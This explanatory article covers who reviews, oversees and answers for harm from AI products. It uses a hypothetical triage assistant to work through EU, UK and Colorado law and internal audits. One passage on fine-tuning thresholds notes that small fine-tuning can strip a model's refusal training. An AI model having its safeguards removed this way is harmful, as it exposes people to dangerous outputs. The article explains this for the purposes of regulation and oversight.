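# Accountability for AI products: who reviews them before release, who oversees them in use, and who answers for harm

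## What accountability for an AI product involves

Accountability for an AI product is the set of duties and procedures that determine who checks the product before release, who oversees it in use, and who answers for any harm it causes. The subject draws on product-safety law, the law of civil wrongs, engineering practice and moral philosophy. It is difficult mainly because few AI products have a single maker. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a hospital or an employer deploys the product, and an individual uses it. Some writers would place most of the responsibility on the company that creates the product, others on the organisation that operates it or on the individual user. Legislators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have divided it in different ways.

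### A triage assistant and the people behind it

In a hypothetical example, a hospital emergency department uses an AI triage assistant. A nurse enters a patient's complaint, age and vital signs, the software proposes an urgency level from one (most urgent) to five, and the nurse accepts or changes it. A woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw. The assistant proposes level four, the nurse accepts it, and the woman waits three hours with an undetected heart attack.

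The system behind that screen starts with a large AI company, the model's creator, which collects text, trains a general-purpose model on it, and pays people to rank the model's answers so that further training favours the better ones. The company designs the model for many uses and may never have thought about hospital triage. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, treat this gap between general design and specific use as a known source of harm, and add that the model's creator may deserve some of the blame if it left the intended uses vague.

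A medical-software firm, the product's creator, then turns the model into an assistant. Its engineers decide what the software should predict, train the model further on old triage records, and choose the measure for comparing versions. The choice of measure matters because a version with excellent overall accuracy can still do badly on heart attacks that present as jaw pain, which are rare in the records. The firm tests the product, and its managers approve the release. For some products, an outside body or a public authority also examines the evidence.

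The hospital buys the assistant and becomes its deployer, the EU law term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Hospital managers choose which patients the assistant covers, train the nurses, and decide how many minutes a nurse has for each case. The nurses are the last people who can catch an error before it reaches a patient.

Some months later the model's creator replaces it with a newer version. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, observe that companies revise frontier models (models at or near the highest capability of their time) without publishing a schedule, and that even the owners poorly understand the new abilities and weaknesses. So the medical-software firm has to retest its product although it changed nothing itself, and the nurses may find that a familiar tool behaves differently. Eventually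 the firm ends support and the hospital switches the assistant off. The records have to be kept after that, because the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), ordinarily sets an outer limit of ten years for claims.

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, concludes that both the creators and the deployers of AI systems should be accountable. The report gives arguments for holding each accountable. Creators make the early decisions and know things about the model that nobody downstream can find out. Deployers control the setting, and some risks appear only there, so one group that wrote to the agency wanted regulators to concentrate on operators. NTIA also concluded that information should travel in both directions, with intended uses passed down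 to the deployer and actual effects reported back to the creator. In the jaw-pain case, the hospital's account of what happened should reach the medical-software firm and, if the fault lies deeper, the model's creator. The agency also cited a 2022 government draft that divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from planning to use, but does not include retirement.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

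Discussions of a case like this one tend to confuse responsibility, accountability and liability. Responsibility is a duty to do something, such as the nurse's duty to look at the patient as well as the screen, or the firm's duty to test for unusual heart attacks. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone with a right to ask, and to face consequences if the explanation fails. Liability is a duty to pay for harm. A firm may be liable even though it met all its responsibilities, and a hospital manager may neglect a responsibility for years without anyone asking for an explanation.

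Usage of these terms varies. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses liability and accountability much as above in its AI principles. Its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* ties liability to adverse legal consequences and accountability to an expectation that organisations can give reasons for their decisions, but it uses responsibility to mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome. People often confuse responsibility with liability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing on who must pay draws attention away from other useful questions, such as who must answer.

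Cooper and colleagues start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and perhaps impose a sanction. A court, a regulator, a professional body or a journalist can be a forum. Cooper and colleagues infer from this that the accountable actor need not be the person who caused the harm. A society may make a company the accountable actor because it has the money or because it is in the best position to explain.

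In practice, accountability requires a named party, a standard, a record and a sanction. Without a named party, the woman's family writes to the hospital, which refers them to the software firm, which refers them to the model's creator. A standard is what the party's conduct is measured against, such as a rule that triage software must reach a certain sensitivity for heart attacks. If there is no standard, there is no basis for rejecting any explanation the party gives. If there is no sanction, giving an explanation is voluntary.

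The record is the easiest of these to overlook. To reconstruct that evening, an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running, what the nurse typed, what the assistant proposed and whether anyone overrode it. The OECD principle therefore calls for datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable throughout a system's life. The European Union's directive goes further. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a plausible claim, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut the presumption.

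Liability comes in two basic forms. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. California law, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". To win a negligence suit, the woman would have to show that somebody fell short, for example because the firm never tested the assistant on unusual heart attacks. If the firm tested as thoroughly as any sensible firm would have, she loses, however badly she was hurt. Strict liability applies even if everyone took reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) rests on the premise that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The woman would still have to prove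 her injury, a defect and the link between them, so strict liability is not automatic. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and one wrong triage level does not obviously make an assistant defective if it is right far more often than nurses working alone.

The law can also hold a company accountable through private lawsuits and public enforcement. In a private lawsuit, the injured person starts the case, must already have suffered harm, and keeps any compensation. In public enforcement, an authority can order a recall or impose a fine before anyone is hurt, but the fine doesn't compensate the people who are injured. Neither route replaces the other, but they affect each other. Under the European Union's product liability directive, a judge deciding whether a product was defective must take a recall into account. A recall alone doesn't create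 a presumption of a defect, but a breach of mandatory safety requirements does if those requirements were meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

### The problem of many hands

Theorists have seen the most trouble with the requirement of a named party. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) describes four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Programmers may treat "bugs" as a fact of nature, people may blame the computer itself, and software companies may claim ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it. The fourth barrier, the problem of many hands, has remained the most prominent in the literature. AIhub credits the phrase to Dennis Thompson.

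She wrote, in a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, that when many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible causes often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". In the triage case, the visible cause is a nurse's click. Earlier decisions made that click likely, including the choice of a test set months before in another city and a staffing plan that left the nurse ninety seconds for the patient.

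Nissenbaum located the difficulty at four levels, which can all operate at once. Companies make software in settings where no one person is responsible for every decision. Separate groups inside and outside the company write separate modules. The finished program then depends on other programs, as the triage assistant might depend on the hospital's patient-record system. Hardware can also fail. If a faulty monitor reported a normal blood pressure, the software may have processed a false reading correctly. A common example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed microswitch, and fewer safety features than earlier versions had. With so many causes, each contributor could regard its own part as small.

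Machine learning makes this worse in a specific way. A company that builds on a pre-trained model takes in a component that is already the work of many hands, and it usually cannot see inside. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, adds that the contributors to a modern model leave no separate modules behind at all. The people who wrote the training text, ranked the answers and drafted the model's guiding principles have all shaped one set of numbers. A flaw from any of them reaches every hospital at once, and when something goes wrong the model is the only party in view, which makes it a convenient thing to blame. (The reverse also happens, when the blame lands on a human overseer who had little control.)

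Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That seems right for much of the triage case, since logs can show whether the monitor or the model was at fault. But logs will not show how to divide the blame between a model's creator that never stated the limits of appropriate use and a firm that never asked about them, because that depends on what each owed the other.

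### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

A more radical worry is that, for some machines, even a perfect record would not identify anyone who could justly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues from a principle with a long history in ethics, that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they could control. Control requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. Ordinary machines fit this principle well, because the operating manual specifies what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

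Matthias argues that learning machines break the arrangement in steps. With a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any error. A neural network has no list of rules to inspect, only numerical weights, so the designer can only test it and observe the results. If the machine also keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends on surroundings the designer never saw, and errors become part of how it learns. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and the operator never could. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine to deserve the blame.

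One of Matthias's examples, which is close to triage, is a system that identifies lung-cancer cells in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. That was sensible, but a false alarm can cause a patient great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer cannot justly answer for this harm if the machine's limits were clear beforehand. He also rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert verify each diagnosis, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert.

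The argument is weaker for the triage assistant than it first looks. Many products built on language models do not learn from each patient; their weights stay fixed until somebody decides to install an update. The hospital also has a nurse at the screen. The point about opacity still holds, because the firm can know that its assistant errs in, for example, three cases in a hundred without knowing which three. Matthias remarks that such a statistic is no guarantee against error and so does not settle who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues note that it can also serve as an excuse. The developers of a skin-cancer detector with an advertised accuracy of 94% can describe each wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%.

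The main reply is that a legislature can decide in advance who is liable, regardless of who controlled the particular output. This depends on separating moral from legal responsibility, which Matthias mostly treats together. Blame may well require control, but a duty to pay requires only a rule with a defensible reason behind it, for instance that the manufacturer chose to sell an unpredictable product and profits from it. The preamble to the European Union's directive covers his case almost exactly: a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The directive lists the manufacturer first, along with the maker of a defective component, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This also partly solves the problem of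 many hands, since the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of the liable companies and leave them to argue about shares. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

California's legislators passed a narrower rule. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and expected courts to struggle with rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. The resulting section of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault. The statute doesn't itself make anyone liable, so a plaintiff who sues in negligence still has to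 prove carelessness.

The reply therefore works for compensation, with some gaps. A manufacturer in the EU can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control, and a maker of opaque models may well be tempted to try this defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, an infringement of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough on its own for a claim. The directive also leaves Matthias's moral claim intact, since a company can pay in full for an error that was nobody's fault. The EU allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who can hold no one liable or whose liable party has gone bankrupt. Matthias had described much the same outcome, with society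 bearing the cost, for a Mars rover that falls into a hole through no one's fault.

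## How the law decides which company is responsible

Product liability determines who pays after harm has happened. Other laws give each company in the supply chain a legal role earlier, often before the product is released, and each role carries duties of testing, oversight and record-keeping. The European Union assigns roles according to what a company does with an AI system, so a role can pass from one company to another. The United Kingdom requires a named company to accept responsibility for a self-driving vehicle before it may drive itself on the road. Colorado divides duties between the developer of a decision-making system and the organisation that uses it.

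### Provider, importer, distributor and deployer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out the most duties for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must already pass an outside check under EU product-safety law. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the hospital's assistant is high-risk.

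Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. An importer is a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available, such as a reseller. The hospital in the triage example is a deployer, but people who use AI in their private lives are not, according to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. One organisation can hold two roles. For example, a hospital whose engineers write a triage tool for its own wards is both provider and deployer.

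| Role | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider (Article 16) | Meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy; run a quality management system; complete the conformity assessment (the check against those requirements before sale); affix the CE mark; register the system where the Act requires it; keep documentation and logs; correct or withdraw a system that falls short |
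| Importer | Check that the provider completed the assessment and documentation and appointed a representative in the EU; hold back a system that appears not to comply |
| Distributor | Check for the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions; hold back a system that appears not to comply |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Follow the instructions for use; assign competent people to oversee the system; make sure that any input data it controls suits the purpose; monitor the system, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk; keep logs for at least six months; inform affected workers and, for many uses, the people whom the decisions concern |

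The provider's duties mostly concern design and the deployer's mostly concern use, but a deployer can only follow the instructions it receives from the provider. If the provider doesn't tell a hospital that the assistant is poor at recognizing unusual heart attacks, the hospital may meet its own duties and still miss the heart attack of the woman with the aching jaw.

The duties in the table do not bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.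 The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

### How another company becomes the provider

Under the amended Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, in place of the original provider, if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces the amended text.

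The rule on names is the easiest to apply. A reseller that puts its logo on the triage assistant takes on the duties of Article 16 even if it changes none of the code, although the companies may allocate those duties differently by contract.

Substantial modification is harder to determine. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) divides the definition into two conditions. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment, but under EU guidance on product rules, the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

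In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys software for ranking job applicants. Its personnel department then starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. That is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr thinks the Act is unclear if the department only retrains the software each year on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, or if it adjusts the scoring weights through a menu the vendor supplied. Schnurr wants the European Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. CERRE, the Brussels research centre that published the paper, receives support for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would gain from a narrow definition. But Schnurr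 also suggests guarding against too narrow a definition by checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a large one.

Because only unforeseen changes count, the original provider has some control over which company is responsible. If its assessment describes future retraining and sets limits on it, customers can retrain within those limits without becoming providers. A narrower assessment is less work for the original provider, but it leaves customers responsible for another assessment if they make changes the first one didn't cover.

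A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose, even if it makes no technical change. For example, a company that licenses a general-purpose chat assistant and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. Article 25 also makes the manufacturer of a regulated product, such as a lift, the provider of an AI safety component in that product if the AI reaches the market under the manufacturer's name.

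When the role of provider passes to another company, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but must still cooperate with its successor. The Omnibus specified that this involves supplying sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. These details matter most when the new provider has only changed the system's name, because it may know almost nothing about how the system works. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the Act does not settle what form this restriction should take, or whether the provider must enforce it with technical safeguards. If a line in the terms of use is enough, the makers of general chat assistants can easily avoid the duty.

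### General-purpose models and fine-tuning

The maker of a general-purpose model has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. It must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce risks.

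If the model goes into a high-risk system, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to this rule, which previously listed systems, tools, services, components and processes. However, Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes a provider that uses a model through a cloud service and has a contract only with the cloud company. The cloud company may not have the information that the provider needs, and the model's creator may never have heard of the provider.

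A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own data) does not usually become the model's provider. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, it becomes one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

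Few companies will come near that figure. Suppose a model's creator trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and a medical-software firm fine-tunes the whole model on 200,000 triage records of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. For a model of fixed size, training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times what the firm used. The test is simple to apply, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behavior changes. A small amount of fine-tuning, far below the threshold, can remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

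The threshold determines only who is responsible for the model. The same firm is still the provider of the triage assistant because it markets that high-risk system under its own name.

### The triage assistant, role by role

In the original example, the model's creator is the provider of a general-purpose model, the medical-software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the hospital is the deployer. The nurse has no separate role in the Act; she is one of the people the hospital assigns to oversee the assistant. If the software firm is in Boston and a Dublin company places the product on the EU market, the Dublin company is the importer. A wholesaler that supplies the product to hospitals is a distributor.

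It is not obvious when the rules start to apply. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, which suggests December 2027, but software that guides treatment often also counts as a medical device, which suggests August 2028. A careful firm would plan for the earlier date.

Suppose the hospital retrains the assistant on its own records because its patients are older than average. If the firm's original assessment covered local retraining and the result stays within the limits the firm set, the hospital remains a deployer. If the firm never planned for retraining, and the new version is better on elderly patients but worse on younger women with jaw pain, the hospital has probably made a substantial modification. That makes it the provider of its own version as well as the deployer. It then needs risk management, technical documentation and a new conformity assessment, which few hospitals have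 the staff to produce. The firm must help, but it is no longer responsible as provider for that version, only for the copies it sold to other hospitals.

Suppose instead that the hospital supplies the unmodified assistant to a smaller hospital. If it keeps the firm's name on the assistant, it acts as a distributor and has to check the paperwork. If it puts its own name on the assistant, it becomes the provider, and the smaller hospital becomes the deployer. If it sells the version that it substantially modified, it is the provider regardless of whose name is on the product.

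### A named company for each self-driving vehicle

In all these cases an authority has to work out a company's role from what it did, sometimes long after the event. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids much of this work. Under the Act's scheme, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself on the road, and each authorisation must designate a company as the "authorised self-driving entity". That company may be the car's manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. It must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and while the authorisation lasts it has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and lawful when the vehicle drives itself.

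The Act then distinguishes this company's responsibilities from those of the people and businesses that use the vehicle. Some vehicles need a "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to take control but is not driving while the automated feature is on. This person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. The person also remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. Other vehicles, such as driverless taxis, can travel without a user-in-charge. A licensed operator must then detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as a taxi stopping in the middle of a junction.

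This is much easier for a passenger or a police officer to use than Article 25, because the authorisation names the responsible company and nobody has to decide whether an update was substantial. The company also cannot excuse itself by blaming the supplier of a camera or a neural network, since it accepted responsibility for how the whole vehicle drives. The immunity follows from the same logic, as the Act treats a vehicle as driving itself only if no human needs to monitor it. A hospital, by contrast, expects the nurse at a triage screen to monitor the system.

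The design depends on conditions that most AI products do not meet. A vehicle has one main function and a registration plate, and the state already decides which vehicles may use the road. A language model can be used for thousands of purposes, many of which its maker never hears about. The British scheme is also largely untested, and in June 2025 the Department for Transport set the second half of 2027 as its target for bringing all of it into force.

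### Developers and deployers in Colorado

Colorado's legislature adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed it to 30 June 2026, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January as the starting date in *A view from DC* (2026).

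The 2024 law would have required both developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law drops that duty and mostly requires companies to pass on information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output materially influences decisions about a person's access to jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. A developer must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail, and how to monitor it and review its output. The developer must also notify them of material updates. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain the system's part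 in it. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Roles move in Colorado too, but only when the use changes. A company that deliberately alters a system so that its intended or advertised use is materially different can become a developer, and the earlier developer drops out if the two are unaffiliated. The statute has no counterpart to the EU rule that the earlier company must help its successor. Retraining that changes accuracy but leaves the use alone does not move the role at all. An employer in Denver could therefore retrain a hiring tool, make it worse for older applicants and remain a deployer, where an employer in Dublin might have become the provider. (Colorado's anti-discrimination law would still apply to the Denver employer.)

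The position of companies in the middle of the chain is still unsettled. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would extend obligations to "midstream developers", according to Byte Back (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the revised October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on its behalf that several provisions went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

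The Colorado law has very little effect on the triage assistant. It exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees from its main duties. Except in employment decisions, it also exempts Colorado health-care providers covered by federal health-privacy law, which include most hospitals. Such a hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but may include it with its other notices on patient rights. The law would not give the woman whose heart attack was missed a right to an explanation of the assistant's part in her case.

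### Where the schemes leave gaps

The EU rules work best when somebody deliberately decides to build or change a system, but staff often start using one in a new way without any such decision. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, which some people in the personnel department then use to summarise and compare job candidates. It is unclear whether the company has thereby changed the assistant's purpose and become a provider. The same could happen in an emergency department if nurses began typing symptoms into a general chatbot. A strict reading would turn thousands of organisations that never meant to build anything into providers, while a loose one would let a hospital avoid the duties by never formally adopting the tool. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse because they may enter a high-risk area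 without anyone choosing to use them there.

Responsibility can also be unclear when each system complies. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four products from different vendors. One estimates a patient's surgical risk, and others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first vendor improves its model for elderly patients, within a plan it declared in advance. Its scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward alarm performs worse although nobody changed it. No vendor has substantially modified its own product, so the role of provider does not pass to anyone else, and the Act does not make clear who should have tested the combination. Only the hospital can see all four products, but it is their deployer rather than their provider.

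The original provider of a system may also not learn that another company has changed it. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The provider of a modified high-risk system must register it in an EU database, but the original provider would have to think to check there.

The gap is widest for open-weight models, whose creators publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A medical-software firm could download such a model from a hosting site and build a triage assistant on it without ever contacting the creator. Under the EU Act, the firm is still responsible as the provider of the assistant, but it may lack information about the model. The Act excuses creators of free and open-source models from preparing documentation for the companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. The rule on written agreements,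 however, exempts open-source tools and components but expressly not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a creator to have an agreement with every firm that puts its model into a high-risk system, even if the model has a million anonymous downloads and the creator cannot know who those firms are. The hosting sites might be able to pass on warnings, but CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) observes that the Act "barely contemplates" such platforms.

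Colorado resolves the conflict in the creator's favour. A company whose component ends up in a covered system without its actual knowledge is not a developer, so the creator of a general open-weight model would normally owe later users nothing under the statute. This is fair to creators who could not have known, but it also gives creators a reason not to ask how their models are used. The British approach instead puts the burden on a company that must vouch for the whole vehicle, whatever model it contains. A triage firm in that position would have to test an open-weight model thoroughly enough to make up for anything its creator didn't disclose, or choose a model whose creator will sign an agreement.

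## The developer's own review before release

For most AI products, the developer's own employees carry out the whole pre-release review, from the first risk assessment to the final approval. The value of their review depends largely on who can refuse a release and what happens to people who do.

### The steps of an internal review

Suppose the medical-software firm, before selling its triage assistant, specifies that it is intended for adult patients in a staffed emergency department, with a nurse confirming every urgency level. Under the EU's AI Act, both the instructions and sales material help define the intended purpose, so a brochure that promises triage without a nurse would widen what the firm has to test. A clinician on staff might refuse to include children because the firm has too few records of them, but she will find it hard to refuse if she reports to the head of sales and a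 large customer wants children included.

Foreseeable misuse is how people will probably use a product despite its instructions. Nurses in a crowded department may accept every proposed level without looking at the patient, and a hospital may start using the assistant for telephone calls. The firm can redesign the product, block the use or warn against it. A warning is the cheapest option and usually the weakest. The product manager who chooses among the three options often has a release date to meet.

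In the risk assessment, reviewers list the possible harms and estimate how severe and how likely each one is. Suppose the firm's customers see 100,000 patients a year, of whom 400 have a heart attack with unusual symptoms. If the assistant misses 5% of those heart attacks, it misses 20 a year. Someone has to accept that number or pay to reduce it, and the analyst who calculated it rarely has the authority to do either.

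The firm should set its thresholds before it runs the tests, because otherwise it can choose whichever measure the product passed. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Suppose the firm requires the assistant to catch 95% of unusual heart attacks, and its test set of 10,000 records contains 40 of them. Overall accuracy is useless here, since missing all 40 would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points. If the assistant catches 38, it passes at exactly 95%. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 99%, and at 83% the assistant would miss 68 people a year instead of the 20 it would miss at 95%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the firm would need to test at least 59 such cases without a miss. A head of testing who reports to the manager who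 built the product could still record 38 out of 40 as a pass, because it formally meets the threshold.

A named person or committee then decides whether to release the product. Some reviewers can veto a release while others can only advise, and their job titles seldom show which. England's National Health Service has long required makers of health software to appoint a registered clinician as safety officer, so the process at least includes someone who could lose a professional licence.

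Finally, the firm keeps a record of the evidence, the decision and any objections. The objections are the most useful part for a later investigator because they show what the firm knew, though a cautious lawyer would prefer to leave them out.

### Where the procedure came from

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adapted much of this procedure to AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, borrowing from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Most of them worked at Google. At the time, outside researchers mostly audited AI systems after release, when the faults had already affected people. Raji and colleagues wanted a company's own auditors, separate from the team building the product, to audit it during development.

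Raji and colleagues' audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors compare the proposed use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could hurt. In mapping, they work out who built what, interview those people and start listing ways the product could fail. They then collect the documents, including "model cards", which are short standard descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. In testing, they try to make the product fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they write a plan for fixing what they found and a summary for the file. After the audit, the company decides whether to release the product. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and they presented the audit as one check among several.

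Large AI companies now routinely publish such documents as "system cards" with major models, and legislators have made similar files compulsory. Companies have been slower to adopt the auditors' independence. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's ethical AI team. Within about a year of its publication, Google had fired Mitchell, and Gebru had left. She says she was fired, while Google says she resigned. The disputes began over a separate research paper on language models rather than a product audit, but they showed how much internal critics depend on their employer.

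### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act makes internal review a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. These procedures must also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider decides who those people are, and the Act does not require the testers to be independent of the people who sell the product.

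The technical file describes the product's intended purpose, main design choices, training data and provisions for human oversight, and explains why the provider chose particular performance measures. The people responsible for the test reports in the file must sign and date them. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity for each system, which gives the signatory's name and position and states that the provider issues it on its sole responsibility. The provider must keep the file and the declaration for ten years.

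For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality system against Article 17, checks the technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the way it developed the product matches the file. No outsider has to see the file before the sale, although an authority can ask for it later. Legislators explained in the Act's preamble that certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the other risks of AI, so providers should normally assess their own systems, at least at first. The exception within Annex III is biometrics, where a provider needs an outside body unless it has fully applied recognised standards. Regulated products follow the rules of their own sector. The triage firm would probably need an outside assessment because EU medical-device law requires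 one for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Self-assessment works better with precise standards, but most of the European ones are still missing. Until they appear, a provider has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate and then certify that it has reached that level.

Many products may never go through this procedure. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A recruitment firm that sells its software in November 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid substantial improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. The 2026 amendments also extended the lighter expectations for small firms' quality systems to companies with fewer than 750 employees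 and a turnover of up to €150 million.

### Published safety frameworks for frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators, and considers its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires companies to describe their measures "in detail" and creates a state office to oversee the companies.

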